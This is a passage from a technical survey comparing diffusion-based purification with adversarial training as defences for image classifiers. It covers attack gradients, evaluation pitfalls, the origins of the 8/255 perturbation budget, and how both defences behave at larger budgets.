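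Exact gradients also lowered the measured accuracy of purifiers that do not use diffusion. SODEF passes its input through a differential equation meant to pull nearby inputs to the same point. Under AutoAttack with adjoint gradients, it seemed to raise accuracy from 53.7% to 57.8%. With exact gradients, accuracy was 49.3%, so the defence made the classifier worse. The accuracy of DISCO, which predicts a clean colour for each pixel, fell from 47.2% under BPDA to zero with exact gradients.

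### Purifiers against adversarial training on CIFAR-10

Lee and Kim used their findings to build a stronger purifier. It purifies each image eight times, with little noise in the first rounds and more in the last two, and averages the predictions from ten complete runs. They compared it with DiffPure and with the network that Gowal and colleagues trained on generated images in 2021. All three used a WideResNet-28-10, and the figures are percentages at 8/255.

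| Defence | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.5 | 66.0 | 63.4 |
| DiffPure | 90.1 | 46.8 | 63.6 |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 90.2 | 55.8 | 70.5 |

Under PGD, adversarial training is ten points more accurate than the better purifier. On the larger WideResNet-70-16, the gap is 12 points (69.0% to 56.9%). The gap is similar on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, where the best adversarially trained network had 60.9% accuracy under AutoAttack and the purifier had 49.7% under PGD.

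The purifier's 55.8% could well be too high. One run of the purifier takes 470 denoising steps, but the strongest attack Lee and Kim found differentiated through only seven. They tried six surrogates and reported the lowest result, which is good practice, but all six used very few steps.

### Why AutoAttack reverses the order

The new purifier scores seven points above adversarial training under AutoAttack but ten points below it under PGD. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so the comparison should use the lower figure for each defence. Adversarial training is then almost eight points ahead, with 63.4% under AutoAttack against the purifier's 55.8% under PGD.

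AutoAttack is a stronger test than PGD for adversarially trained networks but a much weaker one for purifiers, and worse gradients are not the reason. In *ADBM*, which proposes its own purifier, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave both attacks exact gradients and 20 EOT samples per step. A fast version of DiffPure kept 62.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 42.2% under PGD.

They suspect the step size. AutoAttack's versions of PGD shorten their steps when the loss stops improving. With a random purifier, the loss varies from one draw to the next, so the attack may shorten its steps because of noise.

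Another possible cause is that AutoAttack usually stops at the first misclassification, which also weakened it against random transformations. Du and colleagues plotted the loss during an attack and found that it was much lower at the first misclassification than where it later settled. They then ran AutoAttack's main gradient attack, kept the image with the highest loss, and tested it on new random draws. DiffPure's accuracy was 42.8% under this attack, against 41.8% under PGD with a fixed step. The adjustable step size therefore seems to do little harm, so early stopping is the more likely cause.

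### The ImageNet exception at 4/255

On ImageNet, Lee and Kim's purifier did better than adversarial training even under PGD. With a ResNet-50 and a budget of 4/255, its accuracy under attack was 42.2%, compared with 39.1% for the best adversarially trained network and 38.7% for DiffPure. Its accuracy on clean images was also higher than the adversarially trained network's, at 70.7% compared with 63.9%.

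Because ImageNet images need more memory and time than CIFAR-10 images, Lee and Kim ran 20 steps of PGD instead of 200 and, in their other ImageNet tests, called the diffusion model at most ten times per gradient. Stronger attacks have since lowered DiffPure's score on the same kind of classifier. Kang and colleagues reported 28.1%, and Du and colleagues measured 22% using exact gradients and 50 steps, though on only 100 images.

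Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, two adversarially trained ResNet-50s kept 47.2% and 50.3% accuracy, while DiffPure kept 22.2% and Li and colleagues' own purifier kept 25.2%.

None of these tests included Lee and Kim's purifier, so they don't contradict its measured 42.2%. But its lead was three points, and DiffPure, which scored 38.7% in the same experiment, lost ten points or more in each later test. The lead is unlikely to hold against an attack that uses exact gradients.

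### Exact gradients and repeated runs

Du and colleagues ran the most thorough tests, using their MEFA framework. They attacked three purifiers on 510 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, with exact gradients, 100 attack steps and 20 EOT samples. One experiment on DiffPure took nine days. The second purifier follows Blau and colleagues' design, which uses a discrete-step diffusion model.

The third is an energy-based model, a network U that gives realistic images low values. It purifies an image by moving it downhill 1,500 times and adding a little noise z each time:

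x ← x − ½η² · ∇U(x) + η · z.

Here η sets the size of both the move and the noise. The table gives the classifier's percentage accuracy with one purification and with its outputs averaged over 50 purifications.

| Purifier | Clean, 1 run | Clean, 50 runs | Attacked, 1 run | Attacked, 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 89.0 | 93.3 | 45.7 | 42.8 |
| Discrete diffusion | 85.7 | 92.9 | 40.2 | 35.3 |
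| Energy-based | 72.2 | 85.7 | 7.8 | 6.1 |

The energy-based purifier had scored 54.9% in its original evaluation, which used BPDA. Du and colleagues measured the 6.1% on a retrained copy. Each purification step already contains a gradient, so the attacker needs second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in the original network. The copy has smooth activation functions, so its second derivatives are useful to the attacker. Under BPDA the two score similarly, 53.5% for the original and 49.8% for the copy, so the original is probably just as weak.

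Repeated runs matter because the same attacked image can be classified correctly after one run of a random purifier and incorrectly after the next. If each run gives the right label with probability 0.6, a single-run test counts the image as correct 60% of the time, while a majority vote over 50 runs is correct about 90% of the time. If the probability is 0.4, the vote is correct only about 6% of the time. Averaging the classifier's outputs has much the same effect, favoring the label each image usually gets.

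Averaging therefore raises accuracy when most images are usually classified correctly and lowers it when most are usually misclassified. Clean accuracy goes up, while robust accuracy under exact-gradient attacks at 8/255 goes down. BPDA fails on most images, so averaging raised DiffPure's robust accuracy under that attack from 80.4% to 86.1%. Interpreting a five-point change in a purifier's score requires knowing how many runs were averaged.

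Single runs are also unstable. Du and colleagues repeated one experiment three times on the same 60 images. The robust accuracies were 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3% with one run per image, and 55.0%, 56.7% and 58.3% with 50 runs.

Randomness can make a measured accuracy too low, which does not happen with an ordinary network. Kang and colleagues reported an accuracy of 46.9% for DiffPure. Du and colleagues ran the same attack but tested the final images with new random draws, and got 55.5% with one run and 61.6% with 50. They warn that counting an image as broken at its first misclassification overstates the attack's strength, because the purifier has another chance to fail at every step.

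The attack of Kang and colleagues also had an unusual objective. They worried that the gradient would fade over thousands of network layers, so they added a second loss that acts on the intermediate images:

L = L_class + λ · E[α(t) · d(xₜ, x′ₜ)].

L_class is the classification loss, xₜ the image while noise is being added, x′ₜ the image at the same noise level during denoising, d the distance between them, and α(t) a weight. A large distance spoils the reconstruction. Du and colleagues object that the resulting gradient is no longer that of the classification loss, and that the implementation for DiffPure still relied on the adjoint method. In their tests, plain PGD with exact gradients did better.

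### Attack settings behind high scores

Li and colleagues tested whether a longer attack would lower DiffPure's accuracy further. Their results are below, alongside others at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy is in per cent, and the classifiers and test images differ slightly between papers.

| Test of DiffPure | Gradients | PGD steps | EOT samples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | BPDA | 100 | 20 | 80.4 |
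| Lee and Kim | Adjoint | 200 | 20 | 74.4 |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | 200 | 20 | 46.8 |
| Li and colleagues | Exact | 200 | 20 | 45.8 |
| Li and colleagues | Exact | 200 | 40 | 45.6 |
| Li and colleagues | Exact | 400 | 20 | 46.2 |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | 100 | 20 | 43.5 |

More computation makes no visible difference past 100 or 200 attack steps and 20 EOT samples. With 200 attack steps, 20 samples and 100 denoising steps, the attacker already runs the diffusion model 400,000 times for one image.

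Cutting the number of EOT samples raises the accuracy measured under attack. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, attacked DiffPure with 20 PGD steps and measured 69.0% accuracy with one sample per step and 56.0% with ten. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, similarly report 71.9% for a diffusion purifier under PGD with one sample per step and 59.3% with EOT.

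The same caution applies to scores from 2026. *AMRM-Pure* uses AutoAttack with full gradients, under which DiffPure scored about 20 points higher than it did under PGD. *PurSAMERE* uses BPDA for its white-box attacks, and DiffPure scored 80.4% under BPDA.

A long chain of denoising steps can also make a purifier look strong simply because attacking it takes so much computation. Li and colleagues replaced DiffPure's random reverse process with a deterministic one and varied the number of steps. Accuracy under attack was 41.2% with 100 steps and 41.4% with one, so the long chain added almost no robustness. Using one step lowered clean accuracy by less than two points and cut the time to classify an image from 4.4 seconds to 0.06. DiffPure's slowness was once a serious objection, but it matters much less if one step is enough.

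Purifiers score highest against attacks that don't use gradients. Li and colleagues ran three attacks that only query the system. At 8/255, their purifier kept about 91% accuracy, while Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept between 76% and 82%. Both kept 90% under an attack that didn't account for the preprocessor.

An attacker who knows that some purifier is in use can do much better than one who ignores it, even without querying it. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports an attack that computes PGD through one fast diffusion purifier, then tests the resulting images on eight other preprocessors in front of the same classifier. At 4/255, the attack succeeded on 80.4% of images on average. The targets included DiffPure and two purifiers from 2025, SSNI and DCDefense. A purifier's accuracy against an attacker who ignores it is therefore a poor guide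 to its robustness, even when the real purifier stays secret.

### Which scores can stand beside adversarial training

A purifier's robust accuracy is comparable with an adversarially trained network's accuracy under AutoAttack if the attack on the purifier used exact gradients, or a surrogate checked against them, with at least 100 steps and about 20 EOT samples, and if the evaluator tested the finished adversarial images on new draws of the purifier's noise. Both evaluations should also use the same perturbation budget and classifier.

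Li and colleagues come closest to this in a single experiment. Their purifier, ADBM, is an ordinary diffusion model trained further to turn noisy attacked images into clean ones. With a WideResNet-70-16 at 8/255, accuracy under attack was 47.7% for ADBM and 42.2% for DiffPure, compared with 70.7% for Wang and colleagues' network of the same size. The purifier figures come from samples of 512 images, so their standard error is about two points, much smaller than the 23-point gap between ADBM and Wang and colleagues' network.

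Du and colleagues' scores of 42.8% and 35.3% also qualify, and both are far below adversarial training. Among the purifier scores that come close to meeting the standard, the highest are Lee and Kim's 55.8% and, on the larger network, 56.9%. Both are provisional because the surrogate is very short. DiffPure's original 70.64% does not qualify, and neither does any score from BPDA or from an attack on the classifier alone.

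The same experiment supports one of the main arguments for purification, that it protects better against types of attack not used in training. Li and colleagues also ran their strong attack in two other norms, on networks trained only on L-infinity attacks. Under an L2 budget of 1, ADBM kept 63.3% accuracy and Wang and colleagues' network kept 29.0%. Under an L1 budget of 12, which limits the sum of all the changes, they kept 49.6% and 8.5%. DiffPure, which trains on no attacks, kept 60.8% and 44.3%. The purifiers still lead in these two norms, although better gradients have removed their lead at 8/255.

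### Where the remaining robustness comes from

An ordinary classifier has zero accuracy at 8/255, so accuracy of 42% or more still needs explaining. Liu and Wei found that purification moves the attacked image further from the clean one, which contradicts the intuitive explanation that denoising brings it back. Purification raised the largest change to any colour value from 8 colour steps to about 80, and more than tripled the overall (L2) distance to the clean image. A diffusion model redraws fine detail, and most of what it draws differs from the original without affecting the label.

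What the purifier does do, they found, is squeeze nearby images together. They fixed the random noise, so that the purifier f gave the same output every time, and measured how far apart two close inputs ended up:

compression rate = ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ / ‖η‖,

where η is a small random change. A rate of 0.2 means that the change shrinks to a fifth of its size, so it is less likely to carry the image across a decision boundary. They compared three versions of diffusion purification with the same noise setting. With rates of 0.28, 0.23 and 0.20, accuracy under attack was 10.9%, 23.7% and 34.9%.

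Those accuracies are for an attacker who knows the random noise in advance. The version that scored 23.7% against this attacker scored 71.9% under ordinary PGD, and Liu and Wei attribute the difference to randomness that hides the best direction of attack. They estimate that the purifier's noise affects its output about 170 times as much as changes to the input do.

Liu and colleagues reached a similar view by revealing the purifier's noise to the attacker in stages. A purifier that is random only in the forward process, when noise is added, lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew that noise. A purifier that is random in both the forward and reverse processes kept much of its robustness until the attacker knew the noise in both. If the forward noise worked by drowning out the adversarial perturbation, revealing it should have hurt both purifiers about equally. They also found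 that a purified model's loss rises steeply in the direction an attacker who knows the noise would choose. An adversarially trained network's loss stays fairly flat in every direction, so it has no steep direction for randomness to hide.

Researchers still disagree about whether robustness from randomness should count. An attacker who knows the noise is stronger than the one in the standard test, although Liu and colleagues point out that someone who learned the random number generator's seed would know the noise. Without the seed, the attacker needs one change that fools the classifier on most draws of the noise. For many images no such change may exist, in which case the purifier really is robust on those images.

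Liu and Wei think the attack is at fault, because the changes that EOT finds have a correlation of only 0.17 with the best change for a known draw. They predict that averaging over many more samples would bring the two closer and lower the accuracy. The evidence so far is against a quick gain, since doubling the samples from 20 to 40 lowered DiffPure's accuracy by only 0.2 points.

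## Why 8/255 is the usual budget and what it measures

Most of the scores compared so far come from CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but no experiment seems to have led to that choice. Early work on ImageNet settled on a range of perturbations that people barely notice. The 8/255 budget is in the middle of that range, and later researchers adopted it mostly without giving a reason.

### From faint noise on ImageNet to a standard for CIFAR-10

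Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an early argument for limiting the largest change to any pixel. An 8-bit image file discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to treat two pictures differently if every value differs by less than that. Ordinary classifiers do so anyway, because tiny changes add up. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds the results, and the weights have an average size of m. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the harmful direction shifts the total by

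ε · m · n.

The budget is the same for images of any size, but its effect grows with the number of pixels. A 299×299 ImageNet image has about 268,000 colour values, 87 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image.

This argument supports a budget of roughly one colour step, which can be enough to fool a classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave to a photograph by moving each pixel value by the equivalent of one step. A larger budget needs a different justification, and Kurakin and colleagues based theirs on human vision.

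Kurakin and colleagues attacked an Inception v3 network on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, at budgets from 2 to 128. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest budgets, but raising the budget to 32 made little further difference. At 128, accuracy was close to zero, but the noise also made the pictures unrecognisable to people. BIM made finer changes, which left the pictures recognisable and caused more misclassifications, and it stopped improving at a budget of around 48. Kurakin and colleagues kept the rest of their experiments to budgets of 16 or less because people see such changes as slight noise, if they see them at all, and because the attacks already succeeded often enough. They did not base this limit on how much a defence ought to withstand.

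*Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) had put the limit of visibility at nearly the same level, finding that changes above roughly 15 were slightly perceptible on ImageNet. According to *CAAD 2018* (2018), the contest's organisers picked a budget between 4 and 16 when they ran the entries, intending to keep the distortions invisible.

At first, researchers also trained over the whole range of budgets. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) recommends drawing a new budget between 0 and 16 for every training image, because networks trained at one fixed budget became robust only at that budget. Song and colleagues trained the network they compared with PixelDefend in much the same way. Mądry and colleagues instead trained on PGD at a fixed budget of 8 and didn't run into that problem. They wanted the allowed changes to reflect which pictures look alike to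 people, but their main text doesn't explain why they chose 8.

Their network and TRADES, also trained at 8/255, then became the models researchers routinely used to test new attacks. Croce and colleagues took the thresholds for RobustBench from the existing literature, using 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They describe these thresholds as small enough that the true label should stay the same. RobustBench has reinforced the convention, since a developer who wants to rank well has to train for its budget. Of the 186 robust models that Bunzel counted there in 2026, 136 are in the two rankings that use 8/255.

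### Different budgets for digits and photographs

Budgets on MNIST are much larger. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Mądry and colleagues used 0.3, or about 77/255. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that each pixel of a digit essentially records ink or no ink, so people can still read the digit after changes of this size. Mądry and colleagues do not explain their figure, but they point out that no defence can work if an attacker may change each pixel by more than 0.5, because the attacker can then turn any picture into the same plain grey square. An earlier paper had nevertheless reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, but it had tested only with FGSM, which evidently did not produce the grey square.

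Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, but they measured it on preprocessed images with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it does not convert directly into colour steps. Later papers mainly tested budgets between 2/255 and 8/255. The choice of 2/255 seems to have no published rationale of its own.

Researchers first trained and tested ImageNet networks at 16/255, the top of Kurakin and colleagues' range, and later moved to 4/255. Qin, Martens and colleagues tried both budgets in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019). Three networks trained and attacked at 4/255 kept between 39% and 47% accuracy, while three trained and attacked at 16/255 kept less than 8%. In the images attacked at 16/255, Qin and colleagues saw parts of other objects laid over the original one. They suspected that this budget was too large, since adversarial changes are supposed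 to be imperceptible, and called for a debate about what robustness on ImageNet should mean. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) justifies 4/255 only as common practice.

Kurakin and colleagues had seen only faint noise at 16/255, probably because they attacked an ordinary network, which faint noise can fool. Qin and colleagues attacked networks trained to resist such noise, so the perturbation had to resemble another class to fool them. Whether a budget is small enough to preserve the true label therefore depends partly on the classifier being attacked.

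*Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still describes the choice of ε as often arbitrary, based on little more than looking at some attacked images. The paper instead raises ε for each network until accuracy falls to a third of its clean value, so that attacks in different norms can be compared at the same relative loss of accuracy. This method would not suit a comparison of defences by robust accuracy, because every defence would lose the same share of its accuracy by design. Each defence would have to be scored by the ε needed to cause that loss.

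### Attacked pictures that no longer show their labelled class

Bartoldson and colleagues checked whether the true label really survives at 8/255. They had started from a different puzzle: ordinary classifiers get almost every CIFAR-10 image right, but after years of work the best robust accuracy was only 71%. To find out whether more computation would close the gap, they trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million generated images. The images came in seven grades of quality, measured by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real pictures that is zero for a perfect match. They then fitted formulas to the results. With perfect images, the main one is

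L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

where L is the loss on attacked images, N the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. With worse images, B and E take different values, so poor data limits what even a huge network can achieve.

According to the formulas, the previous record holder, a network with 267 million parameters, was too large for the number of images it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images, and AutoAttack accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. A larger training run then produced their best score, 73.71%.

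The long-range forecast is less encouraging, with a predicted ceiling near 90% even with perfect images and unlimited computation. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips of the time. That is roughly a billion times the computation used for the best network in the study, so the forecast extrapolates far beyond the measured results.

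To see what might explain the missing 10%, they looked at the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions, marking each answer as high or low confidence, and then did the same for the clean versions. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images.

The three people averaged about 64% on the attacked images. If they had labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would have been 90.46%, close to the ceiling in the forecast. The same calculation gives 85.31% for GPT-4.

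Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images no longer showed their labelled class. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else. The others showed no clear object. Without the 727 images, the network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the human estimate to 96.46%.

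Bartoldson et al. acknowledge that three colleagues are a small panel. The 90.46% could also be too low or too high. Accuracy on the attacked images was 25% lower than on the clean ones, so the three people also misread more than a tenth of these pictures before any attack. Some of the missing 10% therefore comes from photographs that are hard to make out at 32 by 32 pixels. But AutoAttack is designed to fool the network, and an attack designed to fool people might have lowered their accuracy further.

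The assumption that a perturbation of 8/255 always preserves the label appears to fail for roughly 7% of CIFAR-10 images when the network under attack is very robust, though this is only a rough estimate. More than a quarter of that network's remaining errors are on pictures that people could not reliably label either. This does not change the ranking of the two defences at 8/255, since the best purifiers and the best adversarially trained networks both have accuracies well below 90%.

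### A test of stability, and attackers who face no limit

A fixed small budget is useful because it makes a vague requirement precise, namely that a classifier should not change its answer when a person would see no relevant change. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) use a small mathematical example in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* to show what a test with such a budget can detect.

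Each input in the example belongs to one of two classes, −1 or +1. One strong feature, also −1 or +1, matches the class 95% of the time. Each of the d weak features is mostly noise with a standard deviation of 1, but its mean is shifted towards the correct class by a small amount η. Averaging the weak features cancels most of the noise, so a classifier that relies on them is right more than 99% of the time if η is at least 3/√d. With 3,072 weak features, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, η can be as low as 0.054.

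An attacker with a budget of 2η, here about 0.11, can make every weak feature lean the wrong way. The classifier that relied on them is then right less than 1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature stays at 95%, because so small a change cannot turn −1 into +1. Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can have the best of both. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most

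p / (1 − p) · δ,

where p is how often the strong feature is right. With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy.

A classifier that scores low at a small budget therefore depends on patterns too faint to matter to a person. But the budget also determines which patterns count as too faint. If the attacker could move each feature by only η/2, the weak features would still correlate with the correct label. Tsipras and colleagues say the right set of allowed changes depends on the domain.

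Critics reply that real attackers have no such limit. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) reports no real-world case in which an attacker needed the altered image to be indistinguishable from the original. Someone trying to get a banned image past a filter can crop it, draw on it or choose another one. An attacker who can choose freely among clean test images may not need to alter any, because Bartoldson and colleagues' best network mislabels about one in 16 of them.

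The same paper asks how common attacks must be before a robust classifier is worth its loss of clean accuracy. If attacks make up a share q of all inputs, the robust classifier breaks even with an ordinary one when

q = clean accuracy lost / (clean accuracy lost + robust accuracy gained).

Adversarial logit pairing, a variant of adversarial training, breaks even with an ordinary network when 7.1% of inputs are attacks. The break-even share is lower for newer networks. Wang and colleagues' WideResNet-28-10 has 92.44% clean and 67.31% robust accuracy, and Bunzel reports 96.0% clean accuracy for an ordinary network of that design. If the ordinary network gets every attacked input wrong, the two break even when about 5% of inputs are attacks. This calculation assumes that every attacker stays within 8/255.

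Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that a network trained on small changes to every pixel may still fail when an attacker heavily changes the background, even though a person would easily recognize the picture.

Carlini and colleagues accept that passing a small-budget test does not establish robustness to realistic attacks, but they defend the test because a system that fails it will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker too. This inference holds best when the realistic attacker knows the system as well as the test's attacker does. Li and colleagues' diffusion purifier, for example, did far better against attackers who could only query it.

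A ranking at one budget may also not hold at another, as with TRADES and the PGD-trained network. Even so, *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) surveyed 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences and found that 12 had results for only one budget. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes two studies that compared transformers with convolutional networks and reached different conclusions because they used different budgets. One found the transformers more robust, and the other found no difference.

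## What larger budgets do to each defence

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training outperforms diffusion purification by a wide margin. Larger budgets weaken both defences. Training against attacks of one size gives a network little protection against larger ones, and training against larger ones lowers its accuracy on other inputs. Diffusion purification has to add more noise to cover a larger attack, which also hides more of the image.

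### Training past 8/255

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) compared three adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 against 200-step PGD. The first was an existing network trained at 8/255. They made the other two by training a ResNet-50, already trained at 8/255, for five more passes through the data at a larger budget.

| Training budget | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
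|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 87 | 53 | 18 | 1 |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75 | 56 | 32 | 10 |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33 | 28 | 24 | 16 |

A classifier that gives every image the same label scores 10% on CIFAR-10 at any budget. At 32/255, the network trained at 8/255 scores below 10%, and extending its training to 16/255 raises its accuracy only to 10%. Extending training to 32/255 adds six more points, but the network then mislabels two thirds of unmodified images. The extension to 16/255 is a better trade-off, since it lowers clean accuracy by 12 points and raises accuracy at 16/255 by 14 points.

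Shaeiri and colleagues had first tried to train at the larger budgets from the start. The loss on attacked images did not fall, even on the training set, and changing the architecture, optimiser, learning rate or attack settings made no real difference. The same thing happened on MNIST above a budget of about 0.35. Networks that could resist such attacks did exist, but this training had failed to find them, since the extended networks needed only a few passes from a better starting point. Starting from an ordinary network's weights did not help.

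To see why the starting point matters, they drew a straight line between a network's weights before training, θ₀, and after it, θ₁:

θ(a) = (1 − a) · θ₀ + a · θ₁, for a between 0 and 1.

They then measured the loss on attacked MNIST images at points along the line. When the line started from random weights, the loss curve was bowl-shaped at small budgets, so following the slope downhill led to the trained network. At larger budgets the curve was not bowl-shaped, and a downhill path could end somewhere else. When the line started from a network already trained at a budget of 0.3, the curve was close to a bowl again. One line through a space of many thousands of dimensions is weak evidence, but the explanation fits the success of the extended training.

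On MNIST, a one-bit filter's large lead over the network of Mądry and colleagues at a budget of 0.4 came mostly from that network having been trained only at 0.3. When Shaeiri and colleagues extended such training to 0.4, they reached 90%, slightly above the filter, with clean accuracy still at 98%. Raising the budget gradually from zero during training worked equally well, at 91%.

Direct training at 16/255 does not always stall. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and at 16/255 with several standard methods. They attacked them with GAMA-PGD, a strong gradient attack, and with the gradient-free Square Attack. Two of the methods gave these percentages:

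| Method | Training budget | Clean | GAMA-PGD, 8/255 | GAMA-PGD, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 8/255 | 81.1 | 49.0 | 15.8 | 26.5 |
| PGD training | 16/255 | 64.9 | 46.7 | 26.7 | 32.3 |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.5 | 49.6 | 19.3 | 27.8 |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.3 | 35.6 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

Raising the budget in PGD training to 16/255 increased accuracy under attack at that budget by 11 points but reduced clean accuracy by 16 points. TRADES did worse on every measure when trained at 16/255 than at 8/255, including robustness at 16/255. Raising the training budget is therefore not a reliable way to improve robustness at the new budget.

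### When the attack changes what people see

Addepalli and colleagues blame the loss of clean accuracy on the training labels. In one of their examples, an attack at 16/255 makes a picture of a frog look partly like a deer. Standard adversarial training still labels it a frog, which pushes the network to ignore features that distinguish the two animals.

They call the label a person would give the "oracle" label, and divide the allowed changes into those that preserve it and those that alter it. At 8/255 they treat all changes as preserving it, although attacks on very robust networks can alter it for some images even at that budget. At 16/255 both kinds occur. At 32/255 the attack often alters the label, and they see no practical value in robustness at that budget. If they are right, the 16% that Shaeiri and colleagues obtained at 32/255 matters little, since even a perfect classifier would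 be marked wrong on many of those images.

Their remedy, oracle-aligned adversarial training, treats the two kinds of change differently. With a maximum budget of 16/255, it works as follows:

1. Train on attacks of 4/255 for the first quarter of the run, then raise the budget steadily to 16/255.
2. Until the budget reaches 12/255, train much as TRADES does, so that the output on the attacked image f(x + δ) matches the output on the clean image f(x).
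3. Above 12/255, alternate between two kinds of training batch.
4. In one kind, run PGD at a reference budget of 16/255 or more to get a change δ_ref that may alter what people see. Clip it to the current budget and train the network towards a mixture of two outputs, α · f(x) + (1 − α) · f(x + δ_ref).
5. In the other kind, look for a change that fools the network but leaves the picture looking the same, by maximising L(f(x + δ), y) − λ · LPIPS(x, x + δ). Train the network to give the same output as on the clean image.

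LPIPS measures how different two images look by comparing a neural network's internal responses to them. The usual version, which uses a normally trained network, could not separate the two kinds of change, so Addepalli and colleagues used an adversarially trained network instead.

The mixture in step 4 lets the network assign some probability to "deer" when an image looks partly like a deer. Nobody labels these images during training, so the network's own prediction is used in place of a person's. This is reasonable for a robust network, because attacks on such a network tend to produce images that resemble the wrong class. It is also somewhat circular, because the mixture reduces the penalty when the network is simply mistaken about an image.

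Addepalli and colleagues report that their method beats both TRADES and PGD training at 8/255 and at 16/255. At the larger budget, they rely on attacks like Square Attack because these rarely make a picture resemble another class. In the table above, Square Attack leaves accuracy 6 to 11 points higher than GAMA-PGD does at 16/255. That gap may come partly from images that no longer show their class and partly from Square Attack being weaker. The comparison does not show how much each contributes, so a score under Square Attack at 16/255 should not be compared with a purifier's score under PGD.

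### More noise against a larger attack

A diffusion purifier needs no retraining for a new budget, but someone must choose how much noise it adds. Lee and Kim varied the number of forward steps from 30 to 300 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which raised the variance of the noise from 0.012 to 0.606 for pixel values scaled from −1 to 1. Clean accuracy fell steadily as the number of steps increased, while robust accuracy rose at first and fell after 200 steps. Robust accuracy was 44.8% at 100 steps and 50.4% at 200 with a random reverse process, and 37.2% and 51.3% with a deterministic one.

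Repeating the purification involves a similar trade-off. In a test on ImageNet at 4/255, a second pass raised the robust accuracy of Lee and Kim's method from 19.8% to 25.0% but lowered its clean accuracy from 64.8% to 59.1%.

In *Divide and Conquer*, Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found the same rise and fall for DiffPure on ImageNet. Here t* is again the noise level.

| t* | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
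| 0.2 | 74.0 | 40.6 |
| 0.3 | 72.9 | 48.2 |
| 0.4 | 61.7 | 41.7 |

The budget used for the last column is uncertain. Pei and colleagues give it as 8/255, but their figures for adversarially trained networks match Lee and Kim's measurements at 4/255 to two decimal places. DiffPure's 40.6% is also close to the 38.7% that Lee and Kim found at 4/255. The peak at 0.3 is informative at either budget, but the scores are not reliable evidence about larger budgets.

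Pei and colleagues try to escape the trade-off by adding more noise only where the classifier is looking. They take the classifier's internal activations, mark the regions with the strongest response in a mask M, and combine two noisy copies of the image:

x_mixed = M · x(t_high) + (1 − M) · x(t_low).

With noise levels of 0.4 inside the mask and 0.2 outside it, the paper reports 74.5% clean and 60.1% robust accuracy on ImageNet. The same doubt about the budget applies, and the attack used only 20 steps. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under 200 steps with surrogate gradients, the purifier kept 59.4% accuracy on a WideResNet-28-10, compared with 66.0% for the adversarially trained network that did best under PGD in the paper's table.

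In *NADD*, Nguyen and Ta (2026) instead amplify the noise throughout the diffusion process. They report 44.23% on ImageNet at 4/255 under AutoAttack and call it a record by 2.07 points. The previous record appears to be Lee and Kim's 42.15%, but that was measured under PGD, the stronger attack on purifiers. Lee and Kim also found that the gap between the two attacks widens as the noise increases, so testing with AutoAttack most favours purifiers built around extra noise.

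### Whether the noise drowns the attack

Diffusion purification is usually said to work because the added noise overwhelms the perturbation. A calculation for one CIFAR-10 image shows how far this explanation holds.

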